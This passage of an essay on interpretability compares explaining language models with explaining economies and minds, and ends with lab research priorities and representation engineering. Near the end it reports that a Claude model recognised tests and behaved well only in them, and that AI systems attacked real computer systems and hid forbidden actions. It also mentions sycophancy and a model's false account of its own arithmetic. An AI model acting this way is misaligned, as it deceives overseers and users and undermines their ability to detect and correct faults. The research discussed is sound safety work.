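CarolusRenniusVitellius once thought the definition of a circuit was a detail to fill in later, but now thinks it is the main problem. The essay suggests, as an incomplete proposal, defining circuits as groups of parts that training keeps or removes together. An advantage is that their boundaries would come from the network's history instead of from the task a researcher happened to test. But this would require copies of the network saved throughout training, which outsiders seldom have for the leading models.

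## How far does the comparison with economics hold?

Economists also try to explain a large system of interacting parts, and they have argued for decades about what such explanations can achieve. Several writers have linked economics with neural networks, but in quite different ways.

The most literal version of the comparison is mathematical. Gernhardt and Persson (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Neural and Production Networks*, show that some economic networks obey the same equations as neural networks. They consider Cobb-Douglas agents, such as a firm whose output is the product of its inputs, each raised to a fixed power. Taking logarithms turns this product into a weighted sum, which is also what a neuron computes before it applies a simple function. They conclude that small disturbances can spread through an economy in more complicated ways than economists had thought, and that prices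 can carry enough feedback for the economy as a whole to learn. But this equivalence doesn't make either system easier to explain, because if an economy is a kind of neural network, economists have the same problem as interpretability researchers.

*Computational Economics in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether economic principles can explain and guide the apparently strategic choices of language models. John Horton's *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) uses models in place of people in economic experiments. Economists' debates about method are more useful than such work for judging whether models can be explained, and some writers have applied these debates to machine learning. But Friedrich Hayek and the theorists of aggregate demand were writing about economies, so applying their arguments to language models is an inference.

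### Predicting patterns instead of events

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) borrowed a distinction from the mathematician Warren Weaver. In "unorganized complexity", averages can replace facts about individual parts, as they do for the molecules of a gas. In "organized complexity", the outcome also depends on how particular parts are connected, so averages aren't enough. Hayek put markets in the second group because prices depend on what millions of separate people know.

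Hayek concluded that economists must usually settle for "pattern predictions", which describe the general character of an outcome without its details. His example was a ball game between players of about equal skill. A spectator who knows the rules of various games can soon tell which one is being played and what kinds of move to expect. To predict the winner, the spectator would also need to know the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles throughout the game. He insisted that pattern predictions are still scientific, because events can prove them wrong.

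Some findings about language models already have this form. Faghih and colleagues found that rewording questions barely changes a model's average accuracy but can change many individual answers. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) looks inside the model for "macrostates", patterns that leave out most details of the activations but still help predict what the model does next.

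Yet Hayek's main reason for expecting to predict only patterns doesn't apply to a language model whose files are available. He thought the difficulty lay in finding out the particular facts, and that a computer could easily derive a prediction once someone had them all. Researchers have all the facts about such a model, but deriving a prediction just means running the model, which leaves them with the copy that Holtzman and colleagues called degenerate.

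In *Lesser degrees of explanation*, Scheall distinguishes two problems in Hayek's work. Economists have a "data problem" because they can't collect all the facts their theories require. They may also have a "theory problem", meaning that their theories are too incomplete to give a full explanation even with all the facts. Researchers who study language models come close to having only the theory problem.

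According to the introduction to a recent reprint of Hayek's 1964 essay *The theory of complex phenomena*, he argued there that statistics can teach us little about a population of computers unless we also know the code they run. A language model's weights are its code, but only in compiled form, so having them helps researchers less than Hayek's argument would suggest.

### Why a reliable rule can fail when a government uses it

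Around 1960, many economists believed that a country could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. They based this on the Phillips curve, a pattern in past data in which one tended to rise when the other fell. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas showed how such a pattern could be real and useful for forecasting without giving governments a way to trade higher inflation for lower unemployment.

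In his model, a seller sees the price of her product rise but can't tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. She should produce more only if demand for her product has grown. She therefore compares the rise with the inflation she expected, and produces somewhat more if prices have risen faster than that. For all sellers together, this gives:

output above trend = θβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

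Here β is how strongly sellers respond when they think their own product has become more valuable, and θ is the share of an unexpected price rise that they attribute to their own market. The following invented figures use θβ = 0.5:

| Actual inflation | Output relative to trend if people expect 2% inflation | Output relative to trend if people expect 10% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1% | −5% |
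| 2% | 0 | −4% |
| 4% | +1% | −3% |
| 10% | +4% | 0 |

As long as people expect 2 percent inflation, output in the data is consistently 1 percent higher for every two extra points of inflation. Firms that produce more usually employ more people, so unemployment falls. A government might then aim for permanent inflation of 10 percent, hoping to gain 4 percent in output. Once people expect 10 percent, output returns to its trend and only the inflation remains. More data from the earlier period wouldn't have revealed the mistake. Lucas notes that even adding past inflation rates to the equation wouldn't have improved its fit.

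The slope can change too. Lucas derives

θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where τ² measures how much prices in individual markets vary around the general price level, and σ² measures how unpredictable that general level is. If the two are equal, sellers attribute half of a surprise to their own market. If a new policy makes σ² nine times as large as τ², they attribute only a tenth of it to their own market, and the same surprise has a fifth of the effect on output.

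Lucas also examined a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect as if companies expected it to be permanent. But a company that expects the credit to end soon has a strong reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that if credits lasted one year on average, with an average of five years between them, a credit could have about 4.5 times the estimated effect. He expected a more realistic model to give a somewhat smaller figure.

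Lucas did not deny that economists' models forecast well, but he argued that good forecasts under one policy are no evidence about what would happen under another. The blog post *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) explains that he trusted only models based on "deep parameters", such as people's tastes, the available technology and limits on resources. It argues that the models of Lucas's own school have the same weakness as those he criticised.

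Others tried to repair the existing models. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes a way to simulate a policy while letting people's expectations respond to it.

### Do regularities in a model survive retraining?

Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht apply Lucas's argument to machine learning in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). They warn that modelling how a system changes over time is not enough to avoid the problem Lucas identified, because the models he criticised already did that. A policy can undermine the evidence a model is based on. They expect AI researchers to relearn this lesson.

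This problem affects a language model with fixed weights less than it affects an economy, because the model's response to a given input stays the same however much researchers learn about it. But its users may change their prompts, and attackers may read about its defences, so a rule that predicted its behaviour well last year may do badly on this year's inputs.

A change in training is the closer counterpart to a change of policy, because it alters the model's weights. Evidence suggests that some regularities survive such changes better than others. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed in Transformers of many sizes, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could determine whether a small model learned to add long numbers. Researchers could test this more directly by running the prompts from WeirdChat, a catalogue of odd behaviours, on each model's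 successor and counting how many of the behaviours remain.

A regularity is more likely to break down when it becomes a training target. Millière and Buckner (2024) apply Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, to benchmarks. A test score may correlate with a real ability at first, but once developers optimise for the score, a model may do well on the test without having the ability.

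The same could happen to a rule that explains behaviour. Suppose a medical chatbot gives 1,000 answers. Of the 200 that include the phrase "I'm not certain", 40 percent are wrong. Of the other 800, only 5 percent are wrong. Doctors could therefore treat the phrase as a warning. Now suppose patients dislike it, and the developers train the model to stop using it without making the answers more accurate. All 1,000 answers now sound confident. Doctors relying on the rule, which was correct for the old model, would expect 5 percent of them to be wrong, but 12 percent are.

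An explanation is more likely to remain valid if it includes the reason the regularity exists. For language models, the best candidates for Lucas's deep parameters are probably the training objective, the training data and the network's design. McCoy and others predicted from the training objective that models would count more accurately when the right answer was a common number. Their explanation also implies that this pattern should weaken if, for instance, developers train a model on many graded counting problems. A rule that only records which counts go wrong gives no basis for predicting that change. But training objectives and data are less permanent than people's tastes, because developers can change them whenever they like.

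### Why understanding the parts may not give laws for the whole

Textbook economics assumes that each person chooses consistently and buys the best combination of goods they can afford. In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that this is not enough to make the whole market behave in an orderly way.

A small invented economy shows what can go wrong. Ann owns ten apples and always wants four apples for each loaf of bread. Ben owns ten loaves and always wants four loaves for each apple. They can trade at whatever the price is:

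| Price of an apple, in loaves | Apples Ann wants | Apples Ben wants | Total wanted (ten exist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.67 | 2.22 | 8.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 8.89 | 1.67 | 10.56 |

When apples become more expensive, total demand for them rises. Ann owns the apples, so a higher price makes her richer, and she spends most of her extra wealth on apples. Each person chooses consistently, but their combined choices are inconsistent. At a price of 1, they want 10 apples and 10 loaves between them, though they could afford 10.56 apples and 8.89 loaves. At a price of 2, they want the second combination, though they could still afford the first. The market is also unstable, because if the price rises slightly above 1, demand exceeds supply and pushes the price higher.

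Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, gives the general result. An individual's excess demand is what that person wants at given prices minus what they already own. When we add up these demands for many people, only three properties are sure to remain:

- Total excess demand changes smoothly with prices, without jumps.
- Its total value is zero, because people can spend only what their goods are worth.
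- Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu proved that for any pattern with these three properties, some population of textbook consumers would produce it, as long as no price is too close to zero. Rationality alone therefore doesn't guarantee a single stable set of prices.

Many economists avoided the problem by treating the whole population as one "representative individual". Kirman objects that this individual may prefer one outcome when every real person prefers the other. He also describes a study of limits on how much investors can borrow to buy shares. These limits affect only some investors, so an individual who represented the market beforehand may not represent it afterwards. This suggests that a high-level account of a language model could fail in the same way if further training changed only some of the circuits it summarised.

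A similar result holds for neural networks. With enough neurons, even a simple kind of network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. We can therefore infer very little about what a network does from knowing that it consists of simple units, or even that most of its neurons have one main role. Two networks that fit this description could give patients opposite advice because the connections between their neurons differ.

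But the theorem assumes we know only that individuals are rational. If we knew exactly what each person would buy at every price, we could add up the purchases to get total demand. Researchers have that kind of knowledge about a network, so they may still be able to explain the whole from its parts, but the theorem shows that they need facts about how those parts fit together. Kirman likewise notes that the assumptions that would restore order in a market concern how people relate to one another, for example whether they have the same preferences.

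Inferences from the whole to the parts can also fail. The general price level falls less readily than it rises, and economists had inferred from this that individual firms must treat price cuts and price rises differently. In *A Fallacy of Composition*, Ricardo Caballero argues that the observation doesn't justify that inference. Similarly, a lopsided pattern in a model's answers would not show that any single neuron is lopsided.

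### Explaining a system "as if"

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that a theory's assumptions don't have to be true as long as it predicts well within its intended range. In his best-known example, we can predict an expert billiards player's shots by assuming that he works out the angles mathematically, although he doesn't. Brett Mullins compares the debate that followed with the one about interpretable machine learning in *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020). He reports that few specialists in economic method now fully accept Friedman's view, but that few demand that every assumption be true, since a useful model has to simplify.

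Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition is a good test of this view. If we suppose that the model carries the one, we can predict that it will answer 95 to 36 + 59. The attribution graph shows that it doesn't carry, which makes no difference for correct sums but could matter for mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85, which is ten too low. A model that combines a rough estimate with a separately calculated last digit might give 85 or 105. Carrying the one is an acceptable "as if" explanation of the correct answers, but a poor guide to errors or to what would happen if someone altered part of the network.

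Researchers also need to know how much accuracy an "as if" account loses. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) contrasts economists, who start with a small set of understandable models, with machine learning researchers, who search a much larger set for the best fit. It recommends using machine learning to improve the predictions of economic models while keeping them understandable. Language model researchers have an advantage over economists here, because they can run the model itself to get the best possible prediction and measure exactly how far a simple account falls short of it.

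### Reliable findings without a general theory

Since the 1990s, many economists have put less effort into models of the whole economy and more into finding particular causes and effects. They look for natural experiments, in which events happen to treat similar groups differently. In 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the increase. Employment per restaurant rose by about 0.6 full-time jobs in New Jersey and fell by about 2.2 in Pennsylvania, a difference of about 2.8. They found no sign that the higher wage had reduced employment, although other economists disputed their data.

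A comparison of this kind can be convincing without a theory of the whole labour market, but we can't infer from it what would happen in another industry or if the minimum wage doubled.

Research on language models can make progress in the same way. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, recalls that a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed this in its behaviour, looked for causes informally, and corrected it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for it. Potts, who supports interpretability research, counts this as a missed opportunity for the field. The episode also shows that people can diagnose and correct a particular fault without a general theory, although the correction may not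 help with the next one.

Researchers rarely need to wait for a natural experiment, since they can change one word of a prompt or switch off one neuron and run the model again. But training the largest models is too expensive to repeat for every question. For questions about training, the date when a developer stopped collecting text could serve as a natural experiment. If a model did much better on exam questions published just before that date than on equally difficult ones published just after, it had probably memorised some of the earlier questions.

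### One history, many copies

The biggest difference between the two subjects is repeatability. Nobody can rerun the 1970s with a different monetary policy, but a researcher with a model's weights can rerun and alter copies of it as often as needed. Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. The claim about design is only half right, since nobody chose the weights. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) compares researchers during training to a gardener watching a tomato plant grow. Hayek also ended his lecture with a gardener, as a model for governments, which can provide good conditions for a society but can't shape it in detail.

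A model in use is not a closed system either. People choose what to ask it and act on its answers, which may change what they ask next. In *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) argue that societies have no strict laws because people can read about any supposed law and change their behaviour.

Language models fall in between. A fixed model doesn't learn from a paper unless someone puts the paper in its prompt, but its successor may have that paper in its training data. Törnberg and Uitermark describe a related problem in simulations of society. A model may reproduce the published result of a well-known experiment because that result was in its training data, so researchers can't tell whether the simulated people would otherwise have behaved that way. A published finding about model behaviour could similarly affect how later models behave.

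Repeatability also helps only with the model researchers have. Developers replace their leading models within months, so a team that spends a year explaining one may finish after most users have moved to another. If the team still has the weights, it can keep checking its explanation, but more experiments on the old model can't show that the explanation holds for the new one. Full access removes Hayek's problem of missing facts and makes natural experiments mostly unnecessary, but Lucas's warning still applies each time developers retrain a model. To address this, researchers would have to predict which regularities the next model will keep, then test those predictions when it arrives.

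## How far does the comparison with psychology hold?

Psychologists have long explained people's behaviour without being able to read their brains in any detail, mostly by giving people tasks and recording what they did. Several researchers propose studying language models in the same way, and psychology's record gives some idea of what to expect.

### The model as an experimental subject

Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, called for a science of how machines behave that draws on fields well beyond computer science. OpenEvo's *Machine Behavior & Agency* links their proposal to the zoologist Niko Tinbergen, who asked four questions about any animal behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops during the animal's life, what it is for, and how it evolved. People who ask why a chatbot gave bad medical advice may want different kinds of explanation, and these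 overlap with Tinbergen's questions. For instance, a model's training history roughly corresponds to an animal's development.

Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Psychology*, concentrate on language models and on experiments. The researcher decides beforehand what a model would do if it had some ability or tendency, and what it would do otherwise. Take this argument:

*All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.*

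The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, which becomes obvious if we replace roses with horses. Someone who accepts the argument about roses but rejects the one about horses is probably judging by whether the conclusion is believable. Someone who rejects both may be following the logic or may reject every argument, so the experiment also needs valid arguments as a control. Hagendorff and colleagues report that language models, like people, reason more accurately about familiar and believable situations.

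Such experiments don't require access to a model's weights, and they work as well on large models as on small ones. But a psychologist who finds a bias in this year's students can reasonably expect to find it in next year's, whereas a bias found in one model may be missing from later ones. In 2023 Binz and Schulz showed that GPT-3 made some of the same mistakes as people in classic decision problems. By 2024, according to Hagendorff and colleagues, mistakes of this kind had largely disappeared from the latest models. Those models may have reasoned better, or the problems and their solutions may have been in their training data.

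### Does a personality test measure personality in a model?

In psychology, a construct is a trait or ability that nobody can observe directly, such as extraversion. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the construct it is meant to measure.

Suppose a questionnaire includes "I enjoy parties" and "I prefer to spend my evenings alone". People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other, and their answers help to predict how they spend their weekends. These patterns are the evidence that the questionnaire measures extraversion. A model that tends to agree with any statement would agree with both. It could get the same total as a moderately sociable person, but its score would reflect only its tendency to agree.

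*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) cites a study that found more psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism in GPT models than in the average person. Peereboom and colleagues found that models' answers to two established questionnaires were not related to one another in the way people's answers are. They concluded that the questionnaires don't measure the same traits in models, which may not have such traits at all.

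The scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Researchers use different prompts to make one model imitate people with different personalities and opinions. Hagendorff and colleagues therefore advise treating a score as describing a model under a particular prompt. The model may be adopting a persona, and some researchers now look for personas in its activations. Testing whether a score predicts other behaviour would be a more useful check of its validity. For example, a model that a questionnaire rates as cautious should advise patients to see a doctor more readily than other models do.

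Although reasoning tests have right answers, the same score can mean different things for a person and a model. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so an employer can use an exam result to infer something about abilities the exam didn't cover. We can't assume that a model's abilities are correlated in the same way. An early version of GPT-4 could decode a cipher with a shift of 13 but had trouble with most other shifts, which would be very odd in a person.

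Failure is also ambiguous, because people and models sometimes fail at tasks they can do. Someone who makes a slip in mental arithmetic still knows how to add, and a model that fails a problem in one wording may solve it in another. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion.

Tests designed for people may also fit newer chatbots less well than they fit simple text predictors. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) cites a finding that training a text predictor to act as an assistant makes its behaviour less human-like.

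### Psychology's warnings about itself

The psychologist Paul Meehl complained in 1978 that theories in much of his field were neither refuted nor confirmed. People just lost interest in them. Part of the reason, which he had explained in 1967, was that a typical theory predicted only the direction of a difference, for instance that anxious people would do worse at some task. But in psychology almost everything correlates at least slightly with everything else, so a large enough study will nearly always find a difference, and a worthless theory has about an even chance of predicting its direction correctly.

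This trap is worse for people who study language models, because they can collect data so easily. Suppose a feature of prompts has a correlation of only 0.05 with a feature of the answers. By the usual statistical standard, a study of 100 prompts would detect it less than a tenth of the time, but a study of 10,000, which might take an afternoon, would detect it almost every time. Meehl's remedy was for researchers to make riskier predictions from a theory, such as the size of an effect or a pattern that would be surprising if the theory were false.

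Psychologists also discovered that many of their published findings did not replicate. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported repeating 100 psychology experiments, of which 97 percent had originally produced a statistically significant result. Only 36 percent did so when repeated. Anyone with a model's weights can repeat an experiment exactly, but if a researcher tries 20 wordings and reports only the one that worked, the result may not replicate with any other. *MacBehaviour* (2024) describes studies of machine behaviour as lacking standard procedures and often leaving out details of their methods.

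In *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (2017), Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall blamed some of these troubles on psychologists' preference for explanation. Researchers had built intricate causal accounts of behaviour and fitted them to data they already had, but seldom checked whether the accounts could predict new data. Yarkoni and Westfall recommended the machine learning practice of testing every model on data not used to build it. They expected better prediction to lead eventually to better explanations.

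### A language model that predicts people

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) took this advice about as far as it can go in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, which introduces Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. To make Centaur, they trained Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had seen and done so far. They kept back the data from a tenth of the participants for testing.

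Centaur assigned an average probability of about 64 percent (a geometric mean) to the choice a participant made. The figure was about 57 percent for psychologists' own models, each designed for a particular kind of task, and 56 percent for Llama without the extra training. Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one experiment, and it also predicted choices in several experiments unlike those it was trained on. Since the test included nearly a million responses, almost any difference would have been statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters more. It was small by psychologists' usual standards.

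Critics soon questioned whether Centaur resembles a human mind. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, said that nobody had severely tested it and that simple changes to an experiment made it behave implausibly. O'Grady (2025) reported two of the critics' complaints, that Centaur could recall far more digits and respond faster than any person.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested how far Centaur depends on the task instructions. In one of their four tasks, people learned which trees grow best in two gardens, pressing I to plant a tree and J to reject it. Liu and Ding either removed the instructions, removed all text except the participant's key presses, or replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. A model that followed that order would always answer J, so it should no longer have predicted the original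 participants' choices.

Yet Centaur predicted their choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. Even with only the key presses, it did better on two of the four. Its predictions got worse after every change, so it was using some of the missing information. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical patterns, such as how often people repeat their last choice, as Xie and Zhu (2025) had suspected. That conclusion may be too strong for the false-order test. The descriptions of the trees were still there, and Centaur had learned to predict people who received the real instructions, so ignoring a strange order was a good way to do what it was trained to do.

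Oh and Gobet found evidence against the simplest version of this criticism in smaller models that they trained on the same data. They kept the participants' choices but put placeholders in place of the details of what participants saw and of the results of those choices. The models lost about 76 percent of what they had learned and did worse than chance. They had therefore been using the content of the experiments as well as the pattern of choices.

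Another objection is that a model can predict each step well without being able to behave like a person. For example, a player might choose between two slot machines, one that pays out 80 percent of the time and one that pays out 20 percent, with the rates swapping after 50 rounds. Suppose the player uses the first machine for 55 rounds and the second for the remaining 45. The rule "same choice as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the player's last 99 choices, but a simulated player that started on the first machine and followed this rule would never switch.

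Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on this task, using a simulated learner as the player. Centaur predicted the learner's next choice better than Llama did. But when each model played alone, Centaur switched machines less clearly than Llama, and in some runs it didn't switch at all. Binz and colleagues had tested Centaur playing alone on other tasks and found that it explored unfamiliar options about as much as people do. On one of those tasks, Namazova and colleagues measured different aspects of its play and did not find the human pattern.

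The slot machine task shows why an average score can be misleading. Researchers use it to study how people notice the change, but the switch is one choice in a hundred, so a model can miss it and still score very well.

### Ptolemy and the planets

Bowers and colleagues say that even if Centaur passed all these tests, it wouldn't be clear what psychologists had learned. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of the mind has to rule some things out. No serious theory allows memories that become easier to recall as time passes, or better memory for longer lists of words, but a model like Centaur could learn either pattern from suitable data. This resembles Meehl's complaint, since a theory that would fit any result makes no risky predictions.

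Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, make a similar charge against language models as theories of language. They compare the models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre and predicted the planets' movements very well. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn sometimes appear to move backwards. Ptolemy could predict when, but only by giving each planet an extra circle whose timing happened to be tied to the Sun. In Copernicus's system, which put the Sun at the centre, the planets appear to reverse because the Earth overtakes them. His predictions were less accurate at first, and he needed extra circles of his own, but the Earth's motion explained the link to the Sun that had looked like a separate coincidence for each planet.

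The comparison with Ptolemy's circles is fair to a language model that people use only for predictions. But researchers can also experiment on a language model to learn about language, whereas nobody could learn about planets by taking Ptolemy's circles apart. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes how Misra and Mahowald removed a rare English pattern, as in "a beautiful five days", from a model's training text. The model still learned to accept new examples, apparently by generalising from related phrases. Millière calls this a "how-possibly" explanation. It shows how a learner could acquire the pattern without hearing it, but not that children do it that way. He also accepts that a model can write "it's raining" correctly without explaining why English needs the "it".

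Drawing on the philosopher Emily Sullivan, Millière suggests that the main obstacle may be uncertainty about whether a model works like the thing it stands for, rather than the model's opacity. A match in behaviour doesn't remove that uncertainty. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) found that other language models, given only a description of one of Centaur's tasks, predicted people's choices nearly as well as Centaur did. They warn of an "ascription fallacy", which is to assume that the same theory explains a machine and a person because both produce the same output. A machine psychologist would commit it by explaining a model's bias with a theory of human attention or memory, when the model may have copied the bias from human writing.

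When researchers want to explain a language model itself, rather than use it as a model of the human mind, they don't have to ask whether it works like the thing they are studying. The only problem is that its workings are opaque. They could train a second network to predict a chatbot's answers, as Centaur predicts people's, but they would then have to explain both networks.

### Turning predictions into explanations

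A model can help people explain behaviour even if its own workings are opaque. Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way in a study where people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 produced the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule, and its advantage came from cases where people sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of the two strategies, which fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did and can be stated in one sentence.

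Here, Centaur showed which choices were predictable but still unexplained. Oh and Gobet recommend models like it for this purpose. They say such models can estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all, at least in experiments similar to those in the training data, but are not theories.

*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) goes further, proposing to generate theories from simulated participants while continually checking the simulator against real people. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) tried this with a similar choice between products. Over 25 rounds, AI agents designed experiments, ran them on Centaur and rewrote whichever of two theories did worse. The researchers then tested the resulting theories on ten experiments with people. The better theory's predictions of the share of people choosing a given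 product were typically off by about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 for two standard theories.

Those standard theories were easy to beat, because both ignore how much better one product's rating is than the other's. But the result answers part of the criticism of Centaur. The theories Centaur helped to produce are short enough to read, and they predicted the behaviour of people as well as of Centaur. For this to work, a simulator only has to be right about the cases where the competing theories disagree.

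Researchers can repair a rule about a language model's behaviour in the same way, with the model itself in Centaur's place.

### Do people get trusted on easier terms?

*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* argues that asking for a mechanistic account of AI is a double standard. Society lets people do dangerous jobs based on their behaviour, without scanning their brains, and doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics without a complete account of how either works. The paper argues that researchers should judge every method by how well it predicts behaviour in new situations.

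In its pilot experiment on a small Gemma model, predictions from a linear probe of the model's activations fell to chance on unfamiliar data, while predictions based on outward behaviour remained good. However, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind found a probe that worked almost perfectly on unfamiliar prompts, so neither result settles which approach is better in general.

People's ability to explain themselves is a weak objection to the comparison, because their explanations can be wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 percent the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often work out their reasons from common beliefs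 about what causes such choices. Claude did something similar when it said it had carried the one. Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that a plausible reason, whether from a person or a model, is not evidence of what produced the decision.

There are better reasons to treat people differently from language models. People share a biology, so a doctor who has seen many patients under anaesthetic has good reason to expect the next one to wake up. They also share most of their abilities and weaknesses, which is why a medical exam needs to test only a small part of what a doctor must know. It would be very surprising if a surgeon who had passed every exam gave opposite advice because a patient had reworded a question.

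People also work within institutions that are set up to deal with their mistakes. A doctor's colleagues may notice an error, and the doctor can lose their licence or be sued by a patient. A chatbot can't be penalised in these ways, though its developer can, and a single fault in the chatbot may affect millions of patients before anyone notices.

These differences mean that behavioural evidence supports weaker conclusions about a model than about a person, and something has to make up for that. A mechanistic explanation could do so, but so could restrictions on what the model may do, or far more testing than any person would tolerate. A hospital could put the same case to a chatbot in 10,000 wordings, which it can't do with a surgeon. It could also build up years of records on how the chatbot's advice turned out, as doctors have for lithium, but only if the developer kept the same version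 in use for that long.

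## What do explanations above the level of neurons achieve?

Much of the work in the large laboratories now falls between questionnaires, which use only a model's answers, and circuit tracing, which starts from its smallest parts. Researchers look for large patterns of activation that correspond to an idea, such as "this is a test", and use them to detect or change behaviour. This is top-down explanation, which starts from behaviours or large-scale internal patterns instead of neurons and circuits. It has already helped engineers find faults, but it is less clear how much it explains.

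### From a complete scan to particular faults

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he hoped for an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would very probably find a wide range of faults in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. His confidence came from recent work on features and circuits. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, though he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. He worried that AI would become extremely powerful before the tools were ready.

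The comparison with a scanner combines Amodei's two aims of fully revealing a model's inner workings and diagnosing its problems. Diagnosis may not require full understanding, since a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how the brain works. Two of the leading laboratories have since kept diagnosis as an aim but given full understanding a much lower priority.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind changed direction first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains why the team stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. Its members were disappointed with progress, and sparse autoencoders still left large errors. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the experiment doesn't show what the first part normally does. Models had also begun to carry out long tasks with software tools, so a single behaviour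 could depend on many rounds of calculation. The podcast host Robert Wiblin summarised Nanda as warning that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

The team also changed how it measures progress. It had spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders more accurate without knowing how much accuracy would be enough, or what a given error meant. It now recommends proxy tasks, which have a clear result and stand in for the real aim. For example, one group gives a model a hidden goal, and a second group tries to discover it.

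Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team previously focused on decomposing models fully into parts. It now puts more effort into work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months, and into studying models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Lindsey also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour.

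These decisions are only partly evidence about whether full explanation is possible. They reflect disappointing results, which are evidence of difficulty, but they also reflect a deadline. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the chance that very powerful AI arrives within two to five. A team with more time could reasonably choose differently. Nanda's team also wrote before the neuron experiments of November 2026, and did not rule out that more ambitious work could succeed.

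### Finding a direction from contrasting prompts

Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gave representation engineering its name in 2023. To find a pattern for "this is a test", a researcher writes prompts that state that someone is testing the model, and matching prompts that don't. She runs the model on both groups, records the activations *h* at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

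*v* = average *h* with the statement − average *h* without it

The result *v* is a direction in activation space. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two. If the "test" group's average is (5, 2) and the other group's is (1, 2), then *v* is (4, 0), so only the first number distinguishes the averages. If a new prompt produces the activation (4, 7), its first number is closer to the "test" average. To steer the model away from treating the prompt as a test, the researcher can subtract *v*, which gives (0, 7), and let the calculation continue.

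This simple method did well in a real audit. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's misbehaviour rate on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for test recognition, misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. Google DeepMind's researchers note that the best direction came from a single pair of prompts, and that directions from sparse autoencoders did no better.

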